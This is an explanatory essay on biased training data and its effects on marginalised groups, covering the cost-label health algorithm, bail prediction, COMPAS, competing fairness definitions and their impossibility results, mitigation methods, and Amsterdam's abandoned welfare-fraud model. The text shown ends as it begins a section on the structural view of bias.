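# Biased training data, marginalised groups and human agency

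## What human agency, marginalisation and biased data mean

Algorithmic bias is the tendency of a computer system to treat some groups of people worse than others without a good reason. The worry is as old as computerised decision-making, and it grew once artificial intelligence (AI) came to mean mostly machine learning, in which programs find patterns in records and apply them to new cases. These records might be hiring decisions, medical bills, arrests or a large share of the text on the web. People in unequal societies produced them, so a program that picks up the patterns also picks up the inequality. Ntoutsi, Fafalios and colleagues (2020), in *Bias in Data-driven AI Systems*, define bias as a leaning in an AI system's decisions for or against a person or group, especially one that people consider unfair. The reference to fairness matters because, by their count, computer scientists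 had already proposed more than 20 definitions of it.

Marginalised groups have the most at stake. Marginalisation is the process that keeps a group from having the resources, voice or recognition that others have. Its cause usually lies outside the people it affects. For example, a polling station that gives all its instructions over a loudspeaker might stop deaf people from voting, though deafness itself does not.

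### Agency, and what society has to do with it

Human agency is a person's capacity to form goals they value and to act on them effectively. Philosophers have tended to stress one half of this definition or the other. *Beyond Personhood* (Dai, 2024) separates a "mechanistic" view, on which an agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it, from a "volitional" view, on which an agent makes choices that accord with its own desires. Dai takes the mechanistic view from the political philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. They require only that a system represent how things are, specify how things should be, and intervene when the two do not match, so even a simple robot counts as an agent. The volitional view comes from the philosopher Charles Taylor, who doubted that skill at calculation could make someone a person. Both halves matter for human beings, because a person's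 agency is incomplete if others chose the life plan they carry out so well, or if they know what they want but cannot leave the house.

Agency in this sense is partly socially constructed, meaning that institutions, norms and shared categories help make it what it is. They do this most plainly by shaping the options a person has. Before the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, American lenders could refuse a married woman a loan unless her husband signed for it, and many did. A married woman who wanted to open a shop had an option in 1976 that she had lacked in 1973, even if her talents and wishes had not changed.

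Society also shapes people's goals, and children learn early which jobs people like them do. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) is mostly about how people treat machines, but it draws on a long tradition of social psychology that began with how people treat each other. According to this research, people categorise one another on thin evidence, and the categories create expectations about competence, warmth and trustworthiness that then shape behaviour. A girl whose teachers expect little of her in mathematics may drop the subject without anyone forbidding it, and a person with few options may stop wanting what they cannot have, which philosophers call an adaptive preference.

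The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in the 1980s and 1990s that categories of people differ from categories of rocks because people can find out how experts have classified them. They accept the label, fight it, or start to behave as the description leads everyone to expect. The description then fits less well or fits in a new way, so the experts revise it, and people respond to the revision in turn. Hacking called this the looping effect. One of his main examples was multiple personality, though he did not think the patients were faking. It went from a handful of reported cases in the early 1970s to thousands of diagnoses by the late 1980s, as patients and clinicians learned from each other what the condition looked like.

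A risk score also puts people into a category. *AI-driven high-risk pregnancy prediction* (2026) warns that unequal labelling can make "high-risk" status feel more common and harder to contest among women who are already disadvantaged, and can add to their anxiety. The paper raises this as a possibility and does not measure a loop, but the mechanism is the one Hacking described.

Agency can be socially constructed and still be real. Money exists only because people accept it, yet a person can go bankrupt, and the woman who was refused a loan in 1973 really could not open the shop. People can also act within social constructions and change them. The campaigners who wanted the 1974 law had few of the advantages of the men who ran the banks, but they got it passed. Social construction is, if anything, grounds for some optimism, because people can alter the arrangements they have made.

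Other accounts place agency wholly inside the individual. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat it as a profile of seven capacities that come in degrees: representing the world, having goals, attaching expected values to possible actions, deciding, planning, learning from surprises, and doing all of this without outside control. A list of internal capacities suits their aim of measuring sponge larvae, robot vacuum cleaners and people on the same scale. It is less useful for understanding the shopkeeper's case. Between 1973 and 1976 her ability to plan, decide and learn stayed the same, and Congress changed only her freedom from outside control.

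At the other extreme, *Agents without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) argues that agency is something observers attribute to an individual, not a property the individual has, and that it can vary with the observer and the setting. The paper disputes the claim that AI systems are becoming "more agentic", and cites the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who thought it useless to speak of anyone having more agency or less. This view seems too strong when applied to people. If agency were only what others grant, a society that regarded disabled people as incapable of running their own lives would be right by definition, and nobody could say what it had taken from them. But a weaker claim still holds, that whether others treat you as someone who can decide affects what you are able to decide. A patient has less chance to make decisions about her own care, for example, if her doctor addresses all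 the questions to her daughter.

### How a model learns from data

Suppose a hospital wants to know which of its patients will become seriously ill next year. The developers collect past patients. For each one they have *features*, such as age, diagnoses and medications, and a *label*, which is the thing they want to predict: became ill, or did not. The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers in it, called parameters, that turns a patient's features x into a score f(x). Training means changing the parameters, a little at a time, to make this quantity as small as possible:

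average loss = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

Here n is the number of patients, yᵢ is the label of patient i, and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the score gets further from the label. The developers leave some patients, the *holdout set*, out of training and use them to check that the model works on new cases. A model that sorts cases into classes is called a classifier.

The procedure uses the same arithmetic whether or not the label is the right one, so the y column could hold illnesses, invoices or the opinions of a prejudiced admissions tutor.

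A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, learns in a similar way, but its labels come from the text itself, so nobody has to add them by hand. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each token from those before it. The loss for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose "she" follows "the nurse said that" in 80 passages out of 100 and "he" follows in the other 20 (the numbers are invented). The average loss is then lowest when the model gives "she" a probability of 0.8. A model that minimises this loss reproduces the proportions in its training text. Some models strengthen the link between "nurse" and "she" beyond those proportions, which researchers call bias amplification.

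This stage is called pretraining. Chai and Railton describe it as generic learning algorithms plus exposure to large amounts of data, with no explicit rules, so developers cannot remove a bias about nurses by deleting a line of code. In the next stage, post-training, developers train the model further on examples of good answers and on feedback from people or other models. This shapes how the system behaves and introduces a second set of human judgements.

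### Where inequality enters

Accurate data can still carry inequality, a problem known as historical bias. If a firm hired few women, a correct record of its hiring shows few women, and a model trained on that record will rank women low. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, recalls two well-known cases. Amazon's recruiting algorithm marked down applications from women's colleges, and an admissions program at St George's, a London medical school, screened out women and racial minorities because it was modelled on the school's own earlier decisions. Such bias does not require conscious prejudice. Ntoutsi and colleagues use the term "institutional bias" for procedures that favour some groups simply because most people follow existing norms.

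Deleting the column for race or sex mostly fails to remove bias, because other features stand in for the missing one. In US cities, for example, a person's neighbourhood is a good guide to their race. Ntoutsi and colleagues also give an invented example in which a minority happens to like red cars, as do aggressive drivers, so an insurer that charges more for red cars ends up charging the minority more.

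*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) puts this in mathematical form. Its starting point is a famous experiment with job applications, in which names such as Lakisha and Jamal drew significantly fewer callbacks than names such as Emily and Greg. One can run the same test on an algorithm: feed it two versions of an application that differ only in signs of group membership, and call the average difference in score its bias. Now suppose that past reviewers added b points to the score each man deserved and took b points from each woman. For a model that predicts the reviewers' scores perfectly,

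bias (reviewers' labels) = bias (true labels) + 2b × E[π(man's version) − π(woman's version)]

where E stands for the average over applications and π is the probability, judging only by the model's inputs, that the applicant is a man. If the inputs gave away nothing about sex, the last term would be zero and the reviewers' prejudice would wash out. If they gave it away completely, the model would pass on the full 2b. Better prediction offers no protection here, since the model is already perfect at the task it was given. The first term on the right can also differ from zero, so a model may show some bias on this test even when every label is correct.

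Bias can also enter data through sampling. *AI-driven high-risk pregnancy prediction* points out that hospital records over-represent people who are wealthy, urban, insured and in regular contact with doctors, and under-represent migrants, minority ethnic groups and rural families. Marginalised groups can also be over-represented. Ntoutsi and colleagues give the example of Black Americans in records of drug arrests. This error can create a feedback loop in which a model sends police to places with many past arrests, the police make more arrests there, and the next model learns from those.

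Instruments and labels can be less accurate for one group than for another. Pulse oximeters, the clips that estimate blood oxygen through a fingertip, are less accurate on dark skin, and *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) lists them as a source of racial bias in the health records that now train AI models. Labels cause more trouble because developers often can't observe what matters and use a proxy label instead, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Arrests are used as a proxy for crime, for example, but *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that policing concentrates on poorer neighbourhoods. Coston describes a British case in which the welfare department wanted to detect fraud but used any inaccuracy in a claim as its label, which grouped people who cheated with people who misread the form. Reporters later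 found that the system's errors were unevenly distributed by age, disability and other characteristics.

Developers also have to decide whose data to pool. SCORE2, which European doctors use to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, divides the continent into four regions and adjusts its predictions to the average risk in each. A regional average best reflects the people who make up most of the population. According to *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (2025), Dutch studies found that the score performs worse for people of low socioeconomic status and for people of non-Dutch origin.

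The last factor is where the system is used. The same article discusses an older heart-risk score from the Framingham study in Massachusetts, which predicted well for white people of European descent but overestimated average risk in other populations. The score described the study's participants reasonably well, but problems arose when doctors applied it to people unlike them.

### The algorithm that predicted cost

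The best-documented case of a bad proxy label comes from American health care. The data are old, from 2013 to 2015, and the system was a conventional risk score with no language model in it. The case is still worth examining in detail because Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had access to the inputs, the outputs, the label and the patients' later health, which outside researchers almost never get.

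The product was a commercial algorithm. By industry estimates, health systems applied algorithms of this type to about 200 million people in the United States each year. They used it to choose patients for "high-risk care management", a programme that gives people with complicated illnesses extra nurses and appointments. At the hospital in the study, patients at or above the 97th percentile of the risk score qualified automatically. For those above the 55th, the software prompted their doctor to consider them for the programme. The sample included 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients.

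If the score measures need for care, Black and White patients with the same score should be equally sick, but Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse-controlled diabetes and more severe anaemia than White patients with the same score.

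The algorithm did not use race as an input. The disparity came from the label it was trained to predict, which was each patient's total medical cost in the following year. It predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so the paper points to other barriers, such as transport, work and child care, and to distrust between Black patients and the medical system, some of it well earned. Because less money was spent on Black patients' care, an accurate forecast of spending ranked them as healthier than they were.

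A simulation replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally sick at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real predictor makes such swaps, so the figure is best read as a measure of the gap.

The more practical experiment changed only the label. It used three new models, trained in the same way on two-thirds of the data, again without race, and examined the top 3% of scores in the remaining third.

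| Label the model learned to predict | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models predicted all three outcomes reasonably well, and a developer could have defended using any of them. Yet the share of Black patients among those with the highest scores was nearly twice as large under one model as under another. Doctors made the final decision on many enrolments but corrected little of the problem. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

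The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and also found that Black patients had more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores, an excess of 48,772. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) partly supports these findings. It compared the same kinds of label with a measure of how easily a model learns from each group's data. Among high-risk patients, the gap between Black and White patients was clear with cost labels and undetectable with chronic-condition labels, but it persisted among lower-risk patients.

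The 84% figure does not account for undiagnosed illness. A count of chronic conditions also comes from medical records, which list a condition only if a doctor has diagnosed it. Black patients in the sample made fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.31 a year against 4.94) despite being sicker. If some of their illnesses went undiagnosed, the better label still understates their need, and nobody can tell from the records alone by how much.

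The case also shows why ordinary testing can miss this kind of error. A developer who checked the original algorithm against next year's costs would have found it accurate and fair. Coston proposes also checking whether a model predicts its permitted outcomes better than it predicts something it should not predict, such as race. In an admissions example, the model passed this test for gender but not for race.

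### Kinds of harm

Researchers sort the harms caused by biased systems into a few types. One is allocative harm, which is the loss of a job, loan, treatment or other good because of a biased decision. The patients in the care programme example suffered this harm when the cost label kept them out.

A representational harm demeans, stereotypes or erases a group in what a system says or shows. An early example comes from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that embeddings built from news text completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". Such a sentence does harm by shaping expectations, and therefore the goals people form, rather than by immediately causing someone to lose a job.

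A quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works less well for one group of users than for another. Ntoutsi and colleagues cite a 2018 test by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, in which commercial face-analysis services performed much better on lighter-skinned men than on darker-skinned women. This kind of harm can lead to another. For example, if a bank has closed its branches and its app fails to recognise a customer's face, she also loses the use of her money.

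## The view that bias is a measurable error that can be corrected

Many of the computer scientists and economists who work on algorithmic bias treat it as a technical fault, which they expect to be able to measure, trace to a cause and reduce. They claim that bias is easier to detect and correct in a model than in a person, though few of them think that models start out fair.

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan has studied bias in both people and algorithms. He co-authored the experiment with job applications from Emily, Greg, Lakisha and Jamal, which required about 5,000 invented applications and still didn't reveal which recruiters were biased or how to make them stop. He also co-authored the hospital study, where the evidence was already in the records and a new label removed most of the measured bias. In a 2019 newspaper article, he concluded that biased algorithms are easier to fix than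 biased people.

An auditor can also repeat the name test on a single model, as researchers now do with language models in hiring, but a recruiter who has read one version of an application will remember it when the other arrives. People are also inconsistent. In later work on the American courts, Mullainathan describes judges who differ widely in how they treat the same type of defendant, and who treat similar cases differently from day to day.

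### Bail decisions in New York

The best-known evidence that a model can improve on people comes from bail hearings. Soon after an arrest in New York City, a judge holds a hearing, usually a few minutes long, to decide whether the defendant goes home or waits for trial in jail. State law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court, so the decision depended heavily on a prediction.

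Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a model to predict whether defendants would miss a court date if released, using records of more than 750,000 cases from 2008 to 2013. The model's inputs included the charge and the defendant's criminal record but not race. Judges had released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model put in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released then missed a court date. In a simulation where the model chose whom to jail, missed court dates (which the study counts as crime) fell by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail. The simulation could instead reduce the jail population by up to 41.9% with no increase in missed dates.

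By default, the model would have jailed a slightly higher share of Black defendants than the judges did. But a version required to release every racial group at the same rate still cut missed court dates by about 23%. This requirement reduced the gain by less than two percentage points. A court could impose it by changing the program's settings, but no one has a comparable way to adjust the decisions of several hundred judges.

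These figures depend partly on outcomes that nobody observed. If a judge jailed someone, the records can't show whether that person would have come back to court. Researchers could estimate this from the outcomes of released defendants with similar records, but the judge may have seen something in the courtroom that the records leave out, such as a supportive family or signs of drug use.

The study addressed this by relying on New York assigning cases to judges more or less at random, and on some judges being more lenient than others. It took the defendants whom the lenient judges had released and used the model to hypothetically jail the riskiest, one after another, until it had jailed as many people as a strict judge would. These defendants had all actually been released, so the records contained every outcome needed. The model still did better than the strict judges, so its advantage is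 not just a product of the missing data, although the exact size of the gains rests on assumptions about people who were in jail.

Later work on the same city supports part of this. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. This does not show that judges in general predict badly.

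Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, reached a less reassuring result. They also trained a model on New York cases without using race, and examined how it treated Black and White defendants who would have behaved the same way if released. They too lacked outcomes for defendants who were detained. A judge who released nearly everyone would fill this gap, because cases are assigned to judges at random and that judge's records would show how defendants of each race behave in general. No such judge exists, so they measured how the results changed from strict judges to lenient ones and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%.

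When the model was set to recommend release at the city's average rate of 73%, it did so for White defendants 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. This difference accounted for 77% of the racial gap in its recommendations. A simpler model, similar to a tool that many courts use, did about as badly.

So a model can predict better than judges and still treat equally risky people unequally. The result also shows that measurement can detect discrimination even among people whose behaviour nobody saw. But one bail study tested fairness by equalising release rates, and the other by comparing people who would have behaved alike. Anyone who wants to correct a model has to choose between such tests.

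### Four definitions of fairness

Suppose a model gives each person a score S and flags those above a cut-off as high risk. Ŷ = 1 means the model flags the person, Y = 1 means the person has the outcome, and G is the person's group. Each definition below requires some quantity to be the same in every group.

| Definition | What must be equal across groups | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The share of people the model flags | P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ G) |
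| Equal error rates | The false positive rate (FPR), which is the share flagged among people without the outcome, and the false negative rate (FNR), which is the share missed among people with it | P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = 0, G) and P(Ŷ = 0 ∣ Y = 1, G) |
| Equal precision | The share of flagged people who have the outcome, also called the positive predictive value (PPV) | P(Y = 1 ∣ Ŷ = 1, G) |
| Calibration | The share of people with the outcome at each score s | P(Y = 1 ∣ S = s, G) |

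All four sound reasonable, and different people care about different ones. A defendant who would never reoffend cares about the false positive rate, because it is the chance that the court will wrongly treat someone like her as dangerous. A judge using the scores wants calibration, because if a 7 meant a 60% risk for one group and a 40% risk for another, the judge would have a reason to treat two people with the same score differently because of their race.

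Calibration and equal precision are easy to confuse. Even if a risk score is calibrated, so that each score means the same thing for everybody, the "high risk" label can be right more often for one group than for another. The label covers everyone above the cut-off, and the people above it in one group may tend to have higher scores.

### Why the definitions conflict

A model can't satisfy all of these definitions at once when the groups have different base rates, meaning that the outcome is more common in one group than in the other. Chouldechova (2017) showed this with school algebra in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*.

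Take a group of N people with base rate p. The number who have the outcome is pN, and the model correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. Precision is the number of correct flags divided by all flags, so for every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. That makes pN(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags in total. To get the false positive rate, divide by the number of people without the outcome, which is (1 − p)N:

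FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If a classifier has the same precision (say, 80%) and the same false negative rate (say, 20%) for two groups, but the outcome it predicts is more common in one group than in the other, its false positive rates for the two groups must differ.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People with the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
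| Missed | 100 | 40 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 800 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The model is four times as likely to flag an innocent person in group A as one in group B. Overall, it flags 50% of group A and 20% of group B, so it fails demographic parity too.

One could try to lower group A's false positive rate to 5%. With precision still at 80%, the model could then flag only 125 people in group A, 100 of them correctly, and it would miss 400 of the 500 it should flag. Or one could let group B's false positive rate rise to 20%. Half the model's flags in group B would then be wrong, 160 out of 320.

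Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, with no cut-off. (Two of the three went on to write the bail study.) They ask for calibration in a slightly stricter sense, in which 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 must have the outcome. They also ask that people with the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and that people without it do too. Call these averages x and y. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so

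p = px + (1 − p)y, or p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y

This has to be true for both groups with the same x and y. If the groups have different values of p, the only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, so the model gives every person with the outcome a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0. The three conditions are therefore compatible only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to a judge's private estimates.

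### The COMPAS dispute

Both proofs came out of an argument about COMPAS, a tool made by a company then called Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica obtained the 2013 and 2014 scores of people in Broward County, Florida, and checked who had reoffended within two years. They concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, which Northpointe denied.

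The percentages below come from counts that Leavy, O'Sullivan and Siapera (2020), in *Data, Power and Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, reproduce for 3,696 Black and 2,454 White defendants. (They give the first false positive rate as 47%, but the cells of their table work out at 805 out of 1,795, or 45%.)

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of reoffending | 51% | 39% |
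| Precision of the high-risk label | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica, Northpointe and other researchers all measured COMPAS correctly, but they used different measures. ProPublica compared error rates. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to be labelled high-risk, and among those who did, White defendants were much more likely to be labelled low-risk. Northpointe compared precision, which was about equal for the two groups. Other researchers checked calibration and found that COMPAS satisfied it.

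Chouldechova showed that the imbalance was unavoidable for a tool with equal precision, given those base rates. With the table's numbers, the formula gives a false positive rate of 27% for White defendants, against 45% for Black defendants, even if COMPAS had had the same precision and false negative rate for White defendants as for Black ones. Some critics said ProPublica set the bar for "high risk" too low by counting every score above 4, but the error rates were also far apart with a cut-off of 7.

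ProPublica's figures are therefore good evidence about who suffers from COMPAS's mistakes, but poor evidence that someone built prejudice into it. Chouldechova considers a court that gives every high-risk defendant the longest permitted sentence and everyone else the shortest. Among people who would not reoffend, the average extra penalty for being Black is then the difference between the two sentences multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the sentences are a year apart, the extra penalty is about two and a half months.

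The base rates may also be unreliable. They are based on recorded crime, so if the police watch one group more closely, part of the difference between 51% and 39% reflects that closer attention. The algebra does not correct for this, because it works with any value of p.

### How serious the conflict is

Some researchers respond that the definitions were never good measures of unfairness. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) describes the impossibility theorems as conflicts between "problematic fairness criteria", not as evidence of a more basic limit on fair machine learning.

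A group's false positive rate can fall even when no fewer people are wrongly flagged. Suppose a model wrongly flags 100 of the 500 people arrested in group A who pose no risk, a rate of 20%. If the police then arrest another 500 such people and the model correctly clears them all, the rate drops to 10%, but the same 100 people are still under false suspicion and another 500 have spent a night in a cell. Calibrated scores can also be unfair. A bank could ignore its customers' incomes and give everyone in a district that district's average risk of default. Its scores might be perfectly calibrated by race while it turned away reliable borrowers in poor districts.

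This reply shows that a gap in error rates doesn't prove discrimination, but it leaves engineers without a number they can trust when they try to correct bias. Adding more criteria doesn't solve this problem, because *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify that a model is fair. It also finds that the further apart the base rates are, the more fairness a model has to give up for the same predictive signal.

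Others accept the criteria but doubt that exact equality is necessary. *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) studies models that only have to meet them approximately, and cites research in which the theoretical trade-offs did not always appear in practice. How much this helps depends on the base rates. If they were 22% and 20%, with the same precision and false negative rate as in the invented example, the false positive rates would be 5.6% and 5%, a difference few people would object to. But Kleinberg and colleagues proved that the conditions can hold approximately only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect, and neither was true of the COMPAS data.

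Base rates may also change, since people respond to how institutions treat them. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people who decide whether to comply with a rule partly because of the consequences of being classified. An agency that controls the rewards and penalties can then, in principle, achieve both equal error rates and equal precision, but only by attaching different consequences to the same classification for different groups. Two taxpayers with the same flag might face different fines because of their ethnicity, which most people would find worse than unequal error rates.

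Another option is to change what happens to everyone with a high score. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) calls for the field to move from "formal" fairness, which compares numbers at the moment of decision, to "substantive" fairness, which also considers the inequalities behind the numbers and the consequences of the decision. If a court thinks a defendant may miss a hearing, it can send reminders or arrange supervision instead of detaining them. Some risk tools are already used to decide who gets extra support. In those cases, a false positive mostly wastes a caseworker's time, so a difference in false positive rates matters much less. This seems the most promising of the replies, but it is hardly a technical correction, and it requires funding for caseworkers.

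### Correcting a model before, during and after training

Engineers who have chosen a criterion can enforce it at three stages. The survey by Ntoutsi and colleagues covers dozens of methods, and one from each stage shows how they work.

Before training, developers can reweight the data. A simple scheme, which Toon Calders and colleagues proposed in 2009, gives each person a weight that depends on their group g and label y:

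weight = P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y)

P(g, y) is the share of all people who belong to group g and have label y. In the invented example, a person in group A gets a weight of 0.7 if they have the outcome and 1.3 if they don't. In group B the weights are 1.75 and about 0.81. After weighting, both groups have a base rate of 35%, so group membership no longer predicts the label.

If the real base rates are 50% and 20%, the weighted data misrepresent the population. The model will tend to underestimate risk in group A and overestimate it in group B, and will make more mistakes. If the difference came from prejudiced labels, the weights may bring the model closer to the truth, but its measured accuracy may still fall because the test labels have the same prejudice. Ntoutsi and colleagues warn that the effects of such methods are not well controlled, so developers can't be sure in advance how much the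 methods will improve fairness.

During training, developers can put the criterion into the optimisation. Muhammad Bilal Zafar and colleagues did this in 2017 for logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted features to estimate a probability. Training still minimises the average loss, but subject to a condition:

−c ≤ covariance(group, size of wrong decisions) ≤ c

The size of a wrong decision is how far the person's score lies on the wrong side of the cut-off, and correct decisions count as zero. If one group's members suffer more or larger mistakes, the covariance moves away from zero, and if it goes beyond a limit c, chosen by the developer, the program has to look for other parameters. A model that meets this condition can never have a lower loss on its training data than the best model without it, and as c gets smaller, the loss can only stay the same or rise. The developer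 can plot this loss for different values of c and decide how much of an increase to accept.

Developers can adjust a trained model's decisions without changing the model itself. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* describes a 2016 method by Moritz Hardt and colleagues that equalises false positive and false negative rates between groups by changing some decisions at random. In the earlier example, groups A and B had false positive rates of 20% and 5%. The method would clear a random 4% of the people the model flagged in group B and flag a random 16% of those it cleared. Both groups would then have false positive and false negative rates of 20%.

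Overall accuracy falls from 86% to 80%. Nobody in group A is better off, and another 120 innocent people in group B come under suspicion because they were flagged at random. If the developers have only the model's yes-or-no flags, no other way of equalising both rates produces fewer errors. If they have the scores, they can usually equalise the rates with fewer errors by using a different cut-off for each group. But this requires using each person's group in the decision, which the law often forbids.

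### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam gave the idea that bias can be corrected an unusually fair test. The Netherlands had reason to be careful with fraud detection, since an algorithm had contributed to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents who claimed childcare benefits, and in 2020 a court stopped SyRI, another national system. Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city hoped to investigate fewer welfare applicants, find errors in a larger share of those it investigated, and save €2.4 million a year.

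Smart Check used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and previous benefits. It left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. It used a type of model that lets people see how each fact affects the score. It was trained on 3,400 past investigations, so the labels were the judgements of the city's own staff. More than half of those cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people on welfare.

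The city let journalists examine all this. Privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' data, so the reporters sent their tests to officials, who ran them and returned the totals, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains. The arrangement required some trust, and the city could not fully reproduce a few of its own earlier results. Still, the arrangement produced a rare set of figures for a real public system. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the figures for the first version of the model.

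| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants did worse on the last. As in the COMPAS case, this pattern arose because the two groups had different base rates. The percentages imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data counted as worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch applicants.

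The city chose to equalise the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It also tested its caseworkers, which governments seldom do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The model's errors mainly affected men and migrants. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

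Officials then reweighted the training data, much as in the scheme above. Non-Western applicants whom staff had judged worth investigating counted for less, and those whom staff had cleared counted for more. The gap on the city's chosen measure almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city announced in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

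Elsewhere the correction had made things worse. The share of flags that were wrong now differed substantially more between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and everyone else also grew substantially, and the city had not checked for bias against parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned of this kind of problem. He wrote that a model that was fair to migrants on average might still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes.

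In the summer of 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers would have, and was no better at finding cases that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones.

According to Lighthouse Reports, the model flagged too many applicants because more than half the cases in its training data were suspicious, which made its cut-off too low for ordinary applicants. The city could have raised the cut-off. The reversal is harder to explain. The city had tuned its weights on applications from 2021 and early 2022, and the people who applied in 2023 may have been different. Chance may also have contributed, since there were so few applications.

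The measurements revealed the bias in the first model, in the caseworkers and, within months, in the pilot. The correction worked on the data the engineers had used to make it but failed on new applicants. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher in Eindhoven, says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that one can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. If so, a city that wants to know whether its fix works has to try it on people who need the money.

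The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted another 12 months of testing. But he conceded that the city could not say for certain that the model wasn't discriminating, and in November 2023 the official in charge of social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot. Smart Check had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants. An advisory council that included welfare recipients had asked the city to drop it in March 2022, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. De Zwart thought the city was trying to solve the wrong problem, and suggested an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had never applied.

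Amsterdam went back to using caseworkers, even though it had measured their bias against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that returning to caseworkers was also a decision. Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits such systems, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had systematically tried to correct. The city had promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

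## The view that biased data record unequal power

Amsterdam's advisory council and Hans de Zwart objected to the purpose of Smart Check, so changing its weights could not have answered their objection. Scholars of race, gender and colonialism often object to AI systems in this way, and some computer scientists agree with them. They hold the structural view that the records used to train AI are unequal because some people have the power to classify, investigate and charge others. Evening out a model's numbers does not change who holds that power.

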